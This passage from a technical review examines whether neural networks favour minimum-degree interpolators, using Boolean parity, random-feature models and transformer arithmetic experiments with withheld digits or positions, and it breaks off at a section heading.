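A ReLU model is still biased toward degree 1 over degree 2 and degree 2 over degree 3, but not toward degree 3 over degree 4 or degree 5 over degree 6.

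Abbe and colleagues tested this with the function

x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅

in a 15-bit input, with x₀ frozen at +1. The minimum-degree interpolator omits x₀ from both terms and equals x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅. A random-feature model with the activation (1 + z)⁶ learned this function. The ReLU model replaced the first term with x₁x₂, as forecast, but gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients.

Those two coefficients must add up to 1 to fit the training data, so each is ½. On withheld inputs their terms cancel, leaving an output of x₁x₂. The correct answer is −x₁x₂ − x₃x₄x₅, so the mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. The frozen-bit formula gives an error of 8 for the minimum-degree interpolator.

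The exception did not affect the main random-feature experiments, most of which used ReLU. The forecasts there were that the model would learn single bits in place of pairs, or pairs in place of triples, and ReLU models keep both preferences. Four-bit parity with a frozen bit falls under the exception, because its low-degree alternative has three bits. A ReLU random-feature model with enough units should have leakage ½ on that task at every ambient dimension. The transformer instead learned the three-bit product once the input contained a few irrelevant bits, so the exception does not seem to apply to transformers.

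### Conditions that arithmetic training violates

Networks that learn arithmetic usually train under different conditions from those in the Boolean experiments. The table compares one example, the three-digit addition and multiplication experiments by Ma and colleagues, with the two-bit parity runs in which the transformer learned a function very close to the minimum-degree interpolator.

| | Two-bit parity | Three-digit arithmetic |
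|---|---|---|
| Input values | +1 or −1 | digits from 0 to 9 |
| Irrelevant inputs | 13 of 15 | none for the answer as a whole |
| Training data | every input outside the gap | a small random fraction of all pairs |
| Training loss | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.001, falling during training |
| Positions | learned embeddings | learned embeddings |

Only the last condition is the same. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time would also need a causal mask, although the 16-bit results suggest that the mask matters less if the model keeps its positional embeddings.

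Switching from squared error to cross-entropy changes what the forecast means. Squared error trains the network to output a particular number, so a forecast such as −3 can be checked directly. Cross-entropy trains it to give the correct digit a high probability, and many different underlying scores can do that. The training data therefore no longer specify the values that an interpolator must match, and forecasting the answer requires a further rule for turning polynomial values into digits.

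The number of irrelevant inputs also varies within a single answer. When two three-digit numbers are added or multiplied, the last digit of the result depends on two of the six input digits, the next on four, and the remaining digits on all six. If irrelevant inputs strengthen the bias in arithmetic as they did in four-bit parity, the forecast should be most reliable for the last digit and less reliable for those further left.

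## Inputs that are numbers: the forecast depends on the encoding

The case for minimum-degree bias so far relies on inputs that take only two values, +1 and −1. The square of such an input is always 1, but the squares of digits and other numbers vary, and the bias becomes less reliable.

Pushkin and colleagues introduce the problem with a multiplication example. The target is the product x₁x₂ of two whole numbers, and in every training example at least one factor is 1. The equation has the same form as the one for two-bit parity:

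(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 0, so x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The right-hand side is the only interpolator of degree 1. Its forecast for 3 × 4 is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. In the training data, 3 × 1 is 2 more than 1 × 1 and 1 × 4 is 3 more, and the forecast adds both increases to 1. The forecast is below the correct answer by (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), which is 6 for 3 × 4 and 64 for 9 × 9.

### What a transformer learned

Pushkin and colleagues tested the example on a smaller set of numbers. The input had 15 positions, each holding −1, 0 or 1, and the target was the product of the first two. Of the nine possible pairs, they withheld the four that contain no 1. They trained a 12-layer encoder transformer on 256 new random examples at each step.

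At a learning rate of 0.0001, the coefficients of the learned function fluctuated for the first half of training and then settled close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

Repeated factors count towards the degree, so this polynomial has degree 4. The target has degree 2 and the minimum-degree interpolator has degree 1, so the transformer learned a function of higher degree than either. The last column of the table is this report's calculation from the published coefficients.

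| Withheld pair (x₁, x₂) | Correct answer | Forecast | Learned polynomial | Output from measured coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.00 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.00 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1.00 |

The mean squared error over the four pairs is 6.25 for the forecast and 1.5 for the learned polynomial. No single leakage value can describe the difference, because a mixture of the forecast and the target would need a leakage of 1 to match the first row and ½ to match the other three.

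At a learning rate of 0.00001, the coefficients had not converged after six million steps. Their trend suggested that the x₁x₂ term would become the largest, so the network was not approaching the degree-1 forecast. With binary inputs, the same learning rate did lead to the minimum-degree interpolator. Abbe and colleagues stopped that training once the loss was low enough, whereas Pushkin and colleagues trained for much longer. Early stopping may therefore strengthen the bias, but neither group tested this.

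### A simple rule with a high degree

On these nine pairs, the learned polynomial equals min(x₁, x₂). This observation comes from this report; Pushkin and colleagues do not make it. The rule fits the training data because 1 is the largest available value, so when one number is 1, the other is both the minimum and the product. The minimum is simple to describe, but writing it as a polynomial in −1, 0 and 1 requires the term x₁²x₂². For inputs of ±1, the minimum is the logical AND, which is parity with a leakage of ½.

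The result also helps rule out clipping, which could explain AND-like answers on two-bit parity. Clipping the forecast to the range from −1 to +1 would give −1 on all four withheld pairs here, but the network's output for (0, 0) was almost exactly 0.

Copying the answer from the nearest training example would give the same results as taking the minimum. For (0, −1), the nearest training pair is (1, −1), whose answer is −1. The two pairs nearest to (0, 0) both have the answer 0, and the two nearest to (−1, −1) both have the answer −1. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that close examples may influence what transformers learn, but they do not work out this comparison.

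A larger set of numbers would distinguish the rules. With the digits 1 to 9, taking the minimum no longer fits the training data, because 1 × 4 is 4 but the smaller of 1 and 4 is 1. Copying from the nearest example still fits, and it gives 4 for 3 × 4, since (1, 4) is closer to (3, 4) than (3, 1) is. The minimum-degree forecast is 6, and the correct answer is 12.

### Treating the numbers as symbols

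The transformer looks up each input symbol (−1, 0 or 1) in a table of learned 64-entry vectors, so it never receives the symbols as numbers. Polynomials in the original numbers might therefore be the wrong measure of simplicity for this network.

A common alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each symbol at each position its own input, set to 1 if the symbol is present and 0 otherwise. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study this encoding in kernel models. Like random-feature models, these train only the output weights on top of fixed features. The paper proves that such a model can use a combination of symbols only if that combination appeared in training. For an unseen pair, it can only add a value for the first symbol to a value for the second.

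Suppose a model also fits the training pairs with such a sum, u(x₁) + v(x₂). The examples with a factor of 1 require u(x₁) + v(1) = x₁ and u(1) + v(x₂) = x₂, and u(1) + v(1) must be 1. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

u(x₁) + v(x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

One-hot encoding therefore leads to the same forecast as the original numbers.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found a systematic departure from pure sums, which they call a memorization leak. Kernel models fit part of each training answer with a term specific to that pair, so their sums for new pairs are too small. They observed the same effect in image-recognition networks. In one test, the networks learned to add values attached to two pictures, and every training example included a picture from the category with value 0. On new pairs, the networks' average answers were roughly proportional to the correct sums but smaller.

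The multiplication data have a gap of the same shape, but the transformer did not learn a compressed sum. In any sum of separate values, the outputs for (0, 0) and (−1, −1) have the same total as the outputs for (0, −1) and (−1, 0), but the measured totals are −1.02 and −2.00. Switching to one-hot encoding therefore does not make the forecast correct for this network.

### The constant target and random-feature models

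The transformer did follow the forecast on a simpler task. The target was always 1, each of the 15 inputs ranged from −2 to 2, and x₁ was 1 in every training example. The functions x₁ and x₁² also fit these data, but the transformer learned the constant and ignored x₁. This is weak evidence for a bias toward low degree, because the constant is also the correct answer and almost any preference for simple functions would lead to it.

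Random-feature models often failed on the same target. Pushkin and colleagues trained them on 15 inputs drawn from a normal distribution, again with x₁ fixed at 1. The models divided the output of 1 between a constant and a multiple of x₁. The table gives the coefficient of x₁, which is forecast to be 0. The typical size of the weights is 1/√15 (about 0.26) for "usual" and 0.03 for "small".

| Activation | Coefficient of x₁, usual weights | Coefficient of x₁, small weights |
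|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.374 | 0.001 |
| ReLU | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| ReLU minus 1 | 0.217 | −0.001 |
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.208 | −0.001 |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) | 0.007 | −0.001 |

With the usual weights, only the sigmoid model came close to the forecast. At x₁ = −1, the ReLU model's output was about 0.13 instead of 1. A model with the activation (1 + z)⁴ learned a quadratic function of x₁, two degrees above the minimum.

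The choice of activation mattered much less on the product x₁x₂. With the usual weights, the four activations tested (all in the table except the squared one) gave functions close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the coefficient of the product never exceeded 0.042. The transformer and most of the random-feature models failed on opposite tasks. Although their inputs differed, this contrast is a reason to be wary of using random-feature theory to predict transformers outside the binary case.

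Squares explain why the constant is difficult for a random-feature model. With the activation (1 + z)², each unit computes

(1 + b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)²,

which contains a constant and the squares w₁²x₁², …, w_d²x_d². If the inputs are bits, the squares are constants too, and any unit can supply a constant at little cost. With other numbers the squares vary, so the model must combine units in a way that cancels them while keeping the constant. Every unit contains constants and squares in nearly the same proportion. The cancellation therefore relies on small differences between units, of order 1/√d, and it takes a squared norm of order d.

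A multiple of x₁ also takes a squared norm of order d, so adding irrelevant inputs no longer favours the constant. Pushkin and colleagues calculate the limit. A constant c and a coefficient s on x₁ incur a penalty of about

(d/6)c² + (d/4)s², with c + s = 1.

The minimum is at c = 3/5 and s = 2/5 however large d becomes. The measured coefficient of 0.374 with 15 inputs is already close to that limit.

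### Smaller random weights restore the bias

The last column of the previous table comes from what Pushkin and colleagues call the small-feature regime. The number of inputs stays fixed, and the random weights and biases of the first layer shrink toward zero. Their variance ε replaces the 1/d of the usual model, so building a term of degree k requires a squared norm of order 1/εᵏ. For weights of typical size 0.03, ε is 0.0009, so each additional degree multiplies the required squared norm by roughly 1,100.

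Small weights also remove the problem with squares. With the usual weights, d squares of size about 1/d add up to a total as large as the constant. In the small-feature regime, the squares have size ε and the number of inputs does not grow, so their total is negligible. The activation's value at zero supplies the constant directly.

Pushkin and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm solution then approaches the lowest degree that fits the training data. The theorem holds for any real-valued inputs and any gap, and does not require irrelevant inputs. It assumes a polynomial activation whose coefficients, including the constant, are all nonzero.

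ReLU does not meet the last condition, because its value at zero is zero. Its two results in the table are almost identical because shrinking all the weights and biases by some factor shrinks every ReLU output by the same factor. Larger output weights compensate exactly, so the model learns the same function. Subtracting 1 from ReLU gives it a nonzero value at zero, and the model then learned the constant.

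For real-number inputs, the theorem predicts the degree of the learned function but can leave many possible answers on the withheld inputs. In one experiment, the target was x₂² + x₂ + 1, and x₁ was again always 1 in training. Adding (x₁ − 1) times any linear function to the target leaves the training answers unchanged and keeps the degree at 2. The trained model had degree 2, as predicted, but its output depended on x₁. For bits, the degree profile gives a unique forecast.

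### Placing digits on a circle

Changing the encoding can also restore the bias. Pushkin and colleagues encode the q possible values of an input as the q-th roots of unity, which are equally spaced points on the circle of radius 1 in the complex plane. The value a becomes ωᵃ, where ω = e^(2πi/q) is a rotation by one q-th of a full turn.

Multiplying two points adds their angles, so ωᵃωᵇ = ωᵃ⁺ᵇ. The exponent returns to zero after a full turn, so this is addition modulo q. If x and y are the encoded inputs, the target is xy. In the binary case, q = 2, the points are +1 and −1, and the target is two-bit parity.

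For inputs of this kind, Pushkin and colleagues prove that random-feature models with complex weights again approach the lowest possible degree as the number of inputs grows. The weights can have their usual variance of 1/d. The encoding works because every power of a root is either constant or averages to zero over the circle, so squares no longer interfere with the constant. They report no experiments with this encoding.

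The encoding leads to a surprising forecast when a digit is missing. Suppose the digit c never appears as the first addend in training. The encoded input x then takes only q − 1 values, and the equation that holds throughout training is

V(x) = 0, where V(x) is the product of (x − ωᵏ) over all digits k except c.

V starts with xᵠ⁻¹, so the equation can replace xᵠ⁻¹ with lower powers of x, but it cannot replace anything lower. With ten digits, it replaces only x⁹. The target xy contains x only to the first power, so no replacement applies.

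Any other interpolator has the form xy + h(y)V(x), with h nonzero, and has degree at least q − 1. For q ≥ 4, this exceeds 2, so the target is the minimum-degree interpolator. For q = 3, some alternatives also have degree 2, but they have more squared mass there. The forecast is therefore correct for every sum that contains the missing digit. The same argument works if the digit is missing from both addends. It fails for q = 2, where V(x) is x − 1 and x is a frozen bit.

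Using ordinary integers for the same task changes the forecast. For addition modulo 3 with the digits 0, 1 and 2, the target is a polynomial of degree 4 in the addends a and b. If training withholds every example in which a is 2, a polynomial of degree 3 fits the remaining data, and the one with the smallest coefficients at each degree is a + b + 1.5ab − 1.5ab².

| Withheld sum modulo 3 | Correct answer | Forecast with integers | Forecast on the circle |
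|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 + 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Encoding digits on the circle does not prevent errors from every gap in the training data. Suppose at least one addend is 0 in every training example. Since 0 is encoded as ω⁰ = 1, the examples again satisfy (x − 1)(y − 1) = 0, and the forecast is x + y − 1. For 3 + 4 modulo 10, this gives a point in the direction of the digit 4, at 2.6 times the radius of the circle, but the correct answer is 7. Missing combinations of digits allow a sum to replace the product of the two inputs, which a missing digit does not.

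### Degree relative to an encoding

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* defines the degree profile relative to a chosen set of basic functions, so the forecast depends on that choice. Its example is the target 4x₁ + 3x₂, with x₂ fixed at +1 in training. With the bits x₁ and x₂ as inputs, the forecast is 4x₁ + 3, which is wrong by 6 whenever x₂ is −1. If the model instead receives only u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the target is 5u. The forecast is then correct, because no other function of the form a + bu fits the training data.

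The paper claims the same result for a model that also receives 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. This claim is wrong under the paper's own definition, because 4x₁ + 3 still has less squared mass at degree 1 than the target (16 compared with 25). The encoding corrects the forecast only if it removes information that would allow the wrong answer.

The same paper proves that simplified attention models minimise degree relative to different sets of functions, depending on whether their position encodings are absolute or relative. The network's design can therefore change the forecast even when the data stay the same.

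Some researchers already choose encodings to suit the arithmetic. *Salsa Fresca* (2024), which applies transformers to a problem from cryptography, introduces an "angular embedding" that places integers on a circle. As *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) describes it, each integer x becomes the pair (cos φ, sin φ), with φ = 2πx/q, and a linear layer converts the pair into the vector that the transformer uses. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) uses this embedding for modular addition but uses ordinary tokens for modular multiplication, because the embedding was designed for addition.

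Transformers with ordinary tokens can learn such encodings on their own. *Salsa Fresca* notes that in earlier work on modular arithmetic, the learned vectors moved toward a circle during training, with 0 close to both 1 and q − 1. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) examined a one-layer transformer trained to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. After training on 30% of all pairs, the model eventually answered all the others correctly.

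Nguyen found that the network had arranged the numbers by their discrete logarithms. A number's discrete logarithm here is the power to which 3 must be raised to give that number modulo 113. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so on a circle ordered by logarithm, multiplication becomes rotation. Modulo 7, for example, 3² gives 2 and 3³ gives 6, so 2 × 6 should equal 3⁵, and both are 5 modulo 7.

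Arranged in numerical order, the network's vectors seemed to have no structure, with all frequencies about equally strong. In logarithmic order, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 hidden units responded mainly to a single frequency. About 80% of the training runs with other random seeds produced the same mechanism.

The order of the numbers has a large effect on the degree. If the remainders 0 to 112 lie on a circle in numerical order, multiplication modulo 113 contains every product of powers up to x¹¹²y¹¹² with equal weight, so its degree is 224. If the numbers 1 to 112 lie on a circle in logarithmic order, multiplication is xy, with degree 2. The network's solution would therefore look extremely complex under the first encoding and almost as simple as possible under the second.

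The training data also affect which encoding a transformer learns. Nguyen's network trained on a random sample of pairs, and its logarithmic order emerged only after long training. Training on products in which one factor is always 1 would do little to produce that order. If a symbol is missing from the training data, the examples don't determine where its vector should go. The circle forecast for a missing digit therefore assumes that the digit's vector is already in the right place.

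Researchers can calculate the forecast before training when the inputs are bits encoded as plus or minus 1, because that encoding is fixed. When numbers are presented as tokens, the network partly learns the relevant encoding during training, so the target's degree in the original digits may be a poor predictor of how easily the network learns it.

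## Addition and multiplication with withheld digits or positions

Degree is hard to calculate for numbers presented as tokens because their encodings are learned, but two kinds of gap in arithmetic data still allow definite predictions. One gap removes a pair of digits from a single column, and the other keeps a digit position at zero. Both predictions below are this report's own calculations.

### A missing pair makes the sum one too low

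Consider a network that adds binary numbers, trained on every problem except those in which both numbers end in 1. As before, +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. If x₀ and y₀ are the last bits of the two numbers, the last bit of the answer is their parity, x₀y₀. The carry into the next column is

½(1 + x₀ + y₀ − x₀y₀),

which equals −1 (carry a 1) only when both bits are 1.

The missing combination is the same as in two-bit parity, so x₀y₀ becomes x₀ + y₀ − 1. The prediction for the last bit of the answer is then −3, which is read as a 1 because it is negative. The carry becomes the constant +1, meaning no carry, because that is its value throughout the training data. The other columns are therefore added as if nothing were carried from the last one.

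| Withheld problem | Correct answer | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 (binary 10) | 1 (binary 01) |
| 3 + 1 | 4 (binary 100) | 3 (binary 011) |
| 3 + 3 | 6 (binary 110) | 5 (binary 101) |

The forecast is one too low on every withheld problem, because the last column contributes 1 instead of 2.

As leakage increased, the answers would go from one too low to one too high before becoming correct. If every answer bit has the same leakage α, the carry gets the right sign once α passes ½, but the last bit does so only once α passes ¾. Between these values, the network would carry a 1 and also write a 1 in the last column, giving 1 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 5. Accuracy would therefore stay at 0% until α passed ¾.

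The prediction also depends on how the network outputs its answer. A network trained with squared error to output the sum as a single number should get 1 + 1 right, because that number is a weighted sum of the input bits. It therefore has degree 1 and contains no product to replace.

A network with a different bias, toward applying one rule to all columns, would also give the right answer in binary. In numbers of three or more bits, the third column from the right still contains every combination of two bits and an incoming carry, so the network could learn the rule there. The experiments below withhold digits or positions instead of a pair, so they do not test this forecast.

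### A leading digit that is always zero

Suppose each decimal number has four digits and the first is always 0 in training. Because that digit never changes, the minimum-degree interpolator does not depend on it, whether the inputs are ordinary integers or points on a circle.

| Problem | Correct answer | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 + 5 | 1239 | 234 + 5 = 239 |
| 1234 × 5 | 6170 | 234 × 5 = 1170 |

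For addition, the error is 1,000 times the sum of the two dropped digits. For multiplication, it also depends on the remaining digits. In this example, the dropped 1 should have contributed 1,000 × 5.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* states the general result for binary inputs. If the target depends on any coordinate that stays fixed in training, the minimum-degree interpolator fails on the full input space, and so does a random-feature model trained from zero initialization. The paper also proves that no learning method can avoid this failure for every target. Any two learned functions that agree on the training inputs have the same total error across all the targets that fit the training data, so a method can do well on new coordinates only by favouring some targets over others.

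Ordinary degree does not always distinguish the shortened rule from the correct one. If the output is a single number, the full and shortened sums both have degree 1, and the full and shortened products both have degree 2. The forecast then relies on the degree profile, which favors the function with less squared mass. A simpler reason to expect the same result is that gradient descent in a linear model never updates the weight of an input that is always 0 during training, because that weight has no effect on the output.

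### Models trained on three-digit numbers ignored the fourth digit

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained small GPT-style transformers under almost exactly these conditions. They filled each number's unused positions with zeros and reversed the digits of the answer, so the model wrote the units first. One model trained on 10,000 three-digit additions and another on 50,000 three-digit multiplications. Both reached about 100% accuracy on new three-digit problems and 0% on longer ones.

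The wrong answers followed a rule.

| Problem | Correct answer | Model's answer | Digit-dropping forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1349 + 2705 | 4,054 | 1,054 | 349 + 705 = 1,054 |
| 3128 × 4256 | 13,312,768 | 32,768 | 128 × 256 = 32,768 |

The researchers then ran the models on all 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, 99% of which include at least one four-digit number. They report that for every pair, the output was the sum or product of the numbers formed by each input's last three digits. Changing the thousands digits also left the models' probabilities for each answer digit almost unchanged, so the models were not assigning extra probability to the correct answer.

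The result therefore matches the forecast exactly, even though the training differed from the Boolean experiments in most of the ways listed earlier for three-digit arithmetic. The gap in the training data makes this an unusually easy case, because dropping a digit turns each withheld problem into an ordinary training problem. The forecast is a string of valid digits, so it needs no rule for interpreting a value such as −3.

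For the same reason, the result is weak evidence for a low-degree bias in particular. Any learner that ignores an input that never varied in training would give the same answers. The missing-pair forecast would be a more demanding test, because both bits vary in training and the network must use them.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization* discusses "priming", an earlier technique that adds a tiny share of longer problems to the training data and can greatly improve performance on long inputs. If even one example gives a leading digit a different value, the rule that ignores that digit no longer fits the training data.

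### Modular addition gives a forecast for each length

In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict when digit-dropping is harmless. They trained six-layer models with absolute position embeddings on 100,000 sums modulo p of numbers with up to four digits, then tested them on numbers with up to nine digits.

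To calculate the accuracy, split each number into its last four digits and the rest:

a = 10,000A + a′ and b = 10,000B + b′.

A model that drops the extra digits leaves out 10,000(A + B). Its answer is still correct when p divides this quantity. This is always true for p = 100. For p = 101, which shares no factor with 10,000, A + B must be a multiple of 101, which happens in about one in 101 problems. For p = 150, A + B only needs to be a multiple of 3.

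The formula also predicts zero accuracy in some cases. For two five-digit numbers, A and B are single digits, so A + B is at most 18 and cannot be a multiple of 101. The table compares the long-run forecast with measured accuracy in percent.

| Modulus | Forecast for long numbers | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
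| 150 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| 51 | 1.96 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 201 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For p = 201, the calculation gives zero at both five and six digits, which matches the measured accuracy. Accuracy on long numbers is 100% for modulus 100 and about 1% for modulus 101. A general weakness on long inputs would not explain this difference between adjacent moduli.

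The largest departures from the predicted scores are for moduli that divide 10,000, where digit-dropping should give perfect accuracy. Accuracy fell to 93.5% for p = 200 and 91.4% for p = 50 at nine digits, so the unfamiliar leading digits did reduce accuracy somewhat. The model for p = 150 learned the task only when its training data included some shorter sums.

### One missing digit value is much less harmful

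Training data can also omit a single digit from a position that still varies. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT on three-digit addition without the digit 5 in one chosen position. They used a plain format and a reversed one, in which the model writes the units digit of the answer first. The last column gives the accuracy on the same kind of problem for a model trained with nothing withheld.

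| Position without a 5 | Format | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with a 5 in that position | Same, nothing withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | reversed | 93.31% | 66% | 99.90% |
| Tens | reversed | 98.85% | 94.20% | 99.95% |
| Hundreds | reversed | 97.18% | 85.45% | 100% |
| Units | plain | 85.05% | 76.70% | 87.50% |
| Tens | plain | 85.44% | 78.50% | 88.65% |
| Hundreds | plain | 85.70% | 83.45% | 91.80% |

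These models lost some accuracy but answered at least two thirds of the affected problems correctly, while the models that had never seen a nonzero thousands digit got every longer problem wrong. With the circle encoding, the predicted answer for a missing digit is correct, but with ordinary integers it can be wrong. The results are closer to the circle prediction, with a clear exception in the units column.

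A transformer can transfer what it learns about a digit to a new position because it stores the digit only once. The input vector for a 5 in the units column is usually the learned vector for 5 combined with the learned vector for that position. If 5 never appears in the units column during training, the model still learns the vector for 5 from other columns and the vector for the units position from other digits. It also learns to use the units column, since the other nine digits affect the answer there. If a column is always zero during training, the model still has both vectors, but nothing in training requires it to use that column.

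Lee and colleagues suggest that a missing units digit does the most damage because the units column has no incoming carry, so the model can learn basic digit addition there and reuse it in other columns. A units error can also cause a wrong carry into those columns.

More extreme gaps can remove this ability. In their 2024 work on modular addition, Xu and colleagues note that a model trained only on numbers with large leading digits, such as those above 5, fails on shorter numbers. These have a 0 in that position, and the training data omit both 0 and several of its neighbours.

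### Addition as a matrix to complete

Withholding entire numbers from training caused almost no errors. Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers, and in the reversed format the model still scored 99.99% overall and 100% on problems with the excluded numbers. Each excluded number is a new combination of familiar digits. The units digit of an answer depends on only one digit from each number, and the tens digit depends on two. The numbers left in the training data usually contain the same digits or pairs.

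This result limits another explanation the same researchers considered, low-rank matrix completion. An addition table is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is i + j. Every row is a linear combination of two fixed rows, (1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 2, 3, …), so the matrix has rank 2. If those two rows are known, any two entries in a row determine the rest. An algorithm that looks for a rank-2 matrix can therefore fill in all n² entries of an n-by-n table from a number of known entries roughly proportional to n.

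For two-digit addition, whose table has 10,000 entries, the matrix completion algorithm and the transformer both went from failure to near-perfect accuracy at around 1,500 examples. Low-rank completion thus offers a reason why the ability to add appears so suddenly as the training data grow. But withholding a number from training empties its row and column, and no low-rank method can fill an empty row. The transformer could fill in the missing sums because it received each number's digits, whereas the matrix completion algorithm received only a row label.

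Low rank and low degree also lead to different forecasts for the gaps in earlier sections. If one factor is always 1, the training data fill only the first row and column of the multiplication table. The only rank-1 completion gives the correct answer of 12 for 3 × 4, whereas the minimum-degree forecast is 6. For two-bit parity, the rank-1 completion gives the correct answer of +1 on the withheld input, while the minimum-degree forecast is −3. Transformers got that input wrong, so they do not generally learn the lowest-rank table. The transformer that Pushkin and colleagues trained on products also gave −1 for 0 × −1, where a rank-1 table contains 0.

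For addition, by contrast, minimum degree does better than rank. If at least one addend is 0 in every training example, minimum degree gives i + j, which is correct. Rank alone doesn't determine the answer, because a rank-2 table could contain i + j + cij for any number c.

### Untrained positions and misaligned digits

The digit-dropping experiments filled unused slots with zeros, so every position occurred in training. Without this padding, a longer number also uses token positions that were absent from training. If each position has its own learned embedding, the embeddings for those positions still have their random starting values. The distance between the two numbers' units digits also changes as the numbers grow, so an attention pattern learned from short problems can select the wrong digits.

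*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization* analyses the first problem in a simplified attention model whose attention weights depend only on position. With absolute embeddings and very small starting weights, the model learns a connection of zero between any two positions both outside the training range. With relative embeddings, all pairs of positions at the same distance share one weight, so the model extends to longer inputs exactly when training included every distance the target depends on.

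Addition suits relative positions because the same rule applies in each column. In a 2024 theoretical analysis, Xu and colleagues calculate how often a model limited to nearby columns would fail. A column's answer depends on its own digits and on the carry from the right. The two digits in the column to the right determine that carry unless they add up to 9, in which case it depends on the next column, and so on. A model trained on n-digit numbers should fail only when n − 1 neighbouring columns all add up to 9. Two random digits do so one time in ten, so the probability of this at any given place is about 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹.

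The researchers did not test extrapolation to longer numbers themselves, but they cite earlier work that did. In one study, models with relative embeddings trained on five-digit sums could add 20-digit numbers. Another group trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, using position labels tied to place value, and reached 100 digits.

Multiplication has no such fixed neighbourhood. Each digit of the product depends on all the pairs of input digits whose place values multiply to its own, and longer numbers have more such pairs. Relative embeddings gave little improvement on multiplication.

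Even for addition, relative positions do not align the digits of numbers with different lengths. A transformer with standard relative embeddings, trained on unpadded four-digit addition, failed on five-digit sums. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization* introduces an embedding that compares distances from markers such as the plus and equals signs. With this embedding, accuracy on five-digit sums was nearly perfect after 200,000 training steps.

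A change in layout can cause failure even when every number is familiar. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data), trained one-layer models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The models got 92.0% of the problems right when they were written like 49+07, but only 0.08% when the same problems were written like 049+007.

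A rule that dropped the new digits would have answered all of these padded problems correctly, because the new digits were zeros. But the zeros also moved the plus sign and most of the other digits to new positions. The forecast assumes that the network can tell which token is the tens digit, and here it could not. With three simplified position schemes designed for arithmetic, accuracy on the new layout was still at or near zero. Including padded problems in training raised it to 44.3%, but accuracy on the original layout dropped to 58.9% in these very small models.

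### Position coupling and scratchpads

Position coupling handles alignment directly by giving digits with the same place value the same position number. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) combined it with scratchpads in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*. They also shifted all the position numbers by a random amount during training, so that the model practised with the high ones it would need for longer problems.

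For addition, the scratchpad starts at 0 and records the running total after each number, with the digits reversed. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201 before reversal. Each token has two position numbers, one for its place value and one for the number or running total it belongs to. The model can use these to find the next number to add and line up its digits with the latest total.

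The models trained on adding two to ten numbers of one to ten digits each. The best-performing design, with two layers and two attention heads per layer, had a median accuracy of at least 90.0% on every combination up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The researchers' standard six-layer model reached at least 67.8%. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row. Without a scratchpad, accuracy outside the training range was close to zero, with or without coupling. With the scratchpad but other position methods, the models could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits.

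The multiplication scratchpad lists the product of the first number and each digit of the second, then adds these products with the appropriate shifts. After training on factors of up to ten digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. Models without a scratchpad failed to learn the task even within the training range.

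Degree helps to explain why the scratchpad works. When a model adds 30 numbers at once, each answer digit depends on at least 30 input digits. With running totals, each step involves two digits and a carry, and the training data contains all of their combinations. The correct rule is therefore the only function that fits the training data for that step, as with the written steps for parity.

Degree does not explain the gain from coupling in the same way. The scratchpad steps have the same degree under every position method, so a calculation based on digits would predict that every method succeeds. The calculation is useful only if one describes the inputs by place value instead of token position. A longer number then repeats a familiar column instead of introducing new inputs. As with the attention masks for arithmetic, the researchers supplied the alignment in advance.

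Without a scratchpad, minimum-degree bias predicts that a model will ignore an eleventh number if that number's slot was always empty in training. Cho and colleagues tested a model with a different position method on sums of 11 numbers and found that it attended to digits in all 11 when it wrote a digit of the answer. Attention does not prove that a digit affects the answer, but the model's failure does not appear to come from ignoring digits.

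### Errors in carries and in combining digits

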